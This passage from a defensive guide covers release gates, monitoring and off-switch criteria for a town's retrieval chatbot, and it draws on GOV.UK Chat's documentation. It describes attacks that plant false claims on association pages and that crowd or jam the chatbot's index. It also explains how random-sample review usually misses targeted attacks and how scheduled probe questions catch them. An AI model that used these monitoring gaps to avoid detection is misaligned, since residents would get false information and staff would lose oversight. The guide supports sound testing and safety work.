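The version fails on crowding, so the town doesn't release it. The limits have no range because most of their conditions depend on fixed rules in the software, which either hold or don't. The thresholds for planted claims and crowding are looser than the 1% for critical questions because they cover subjects on which associations may write, whereas the chatbot answers questions about fees and deadlines only from council pages.

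Under the town's override rule, the head of resident services, who doesn't manage the developers, may accept a failed gate for up to four weeks. He or she must write down the reason, the expected harm and a temporary safeguard. Nobody may override the gates for critical questions or limits on use.

One possible safeguard is to leave the associations' pages out of the index until the developers fix the ranking. Because this changes the index, the town has to run the ordinary questions again. If 30 of the 276 correct answers came only from association pages, the score would drop to 82%, and the version would fail the first gate instead. The head of resident services would then have to choose between keeping the old version and releasing a less useful one.

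After the developers make a fix, the tester writes new planted pages before repeating the crowding test, because a test on the old pages would show only whether the fix works on pages the developers have already studied.

### Watching the chatbot after release

Live monitoring is used to find failures that the gates missed and attacks that began later. GDS combines it with automated tests and expert review to evaluate GOV.UK Chat. Programs watch the chatbot continuously and flag possible safety or quality problems for a person to review. The team can observe how people use it through an administrative area, and the system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, long enough to trace most complaints.

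An employee who reads a random sample of answers will find common faults but seldom a targeted attack. If five of the week's 1,000 answers repeat a planted claim and the employee reads 50, the chance of seeing even one of the five is only 23%.

Test questions sent to the live chatbot work better for subjects the town knows are important. Asking the ten critical questions every hour costs 2.40 euros a day. If a planted page changes 40% of the answers to one of them, the chance that six hourly checks all miss it is 0.6⁶, or under 5%. The town should vary the wording of these questions and exclude them from its statistics on residents.

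For other subjects, a program can compare each week with the weeks before it. A sudden rise in refusals about allotments may be a sign of jamming. It is also worth checking a page that entered the index on Tuesday and appears in a tenth of all citations by Friday, or a source whose share of the top five places has doubled. These changes often have innocent causes, such as a new fee or a storm that everyone asks about. The soft launch of GOV.UK Chat also helped here, because several quiet weeks give a team a record of normal behaviour to compare with.

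### When to switch the chatbot off

An off switch is useful only if someone has permission to use it, can reach it and knows when to use it. According to GDS's *Turning GOV.UK Chat off*, a member of staff needs two permissions, one to enter the administrative area and another to change its settings. That person can switch off the web version and the connection used by the app separately, and must leave a comment so that others can see why. Every request then gets an error code meaning that the service is unavailable. The instructions suggest practising on a developer's copy, but they don't list events that should lead to a shutdown. GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat* refers staff to a separate document for the differences in how they escalate a problem.

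The town can write its conditions down in advance, so that an employee on night duty doesn't have to weigh the embarrassment of a shutdown against a risk that is hard to judge. These are again invented:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A resident reports a wrong fee or deadline, and an employee confirms it | Replace written answers on that subject with links to council pages |
| The chatbot gets the same critical question wrong in two hourly checks in a row | The same, automatically |
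| Several false pages come from one association | Hide all of that association's pages |
| An answer reaches a resident without passing the guardrails | Switch off the whole chatbot |
| Spending continues after the daily cap | Switch off the whole chatbot and disable its key with the provider |
| The chatbot gives a false emergency number | Switch off the whole chatbot |

The partial measures keep most of the service running, which makes staff more willing to act early. Disabling the key also locks out anyone who has stolen it.

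At least two people should be able to carry out each action at any hour, and the town should practise twice a year. Before the chatbot goes back into service, the tester adds the failure to the attack set and runs all the gates again, because an emergency repair also changes the prompt, the index or the settings.
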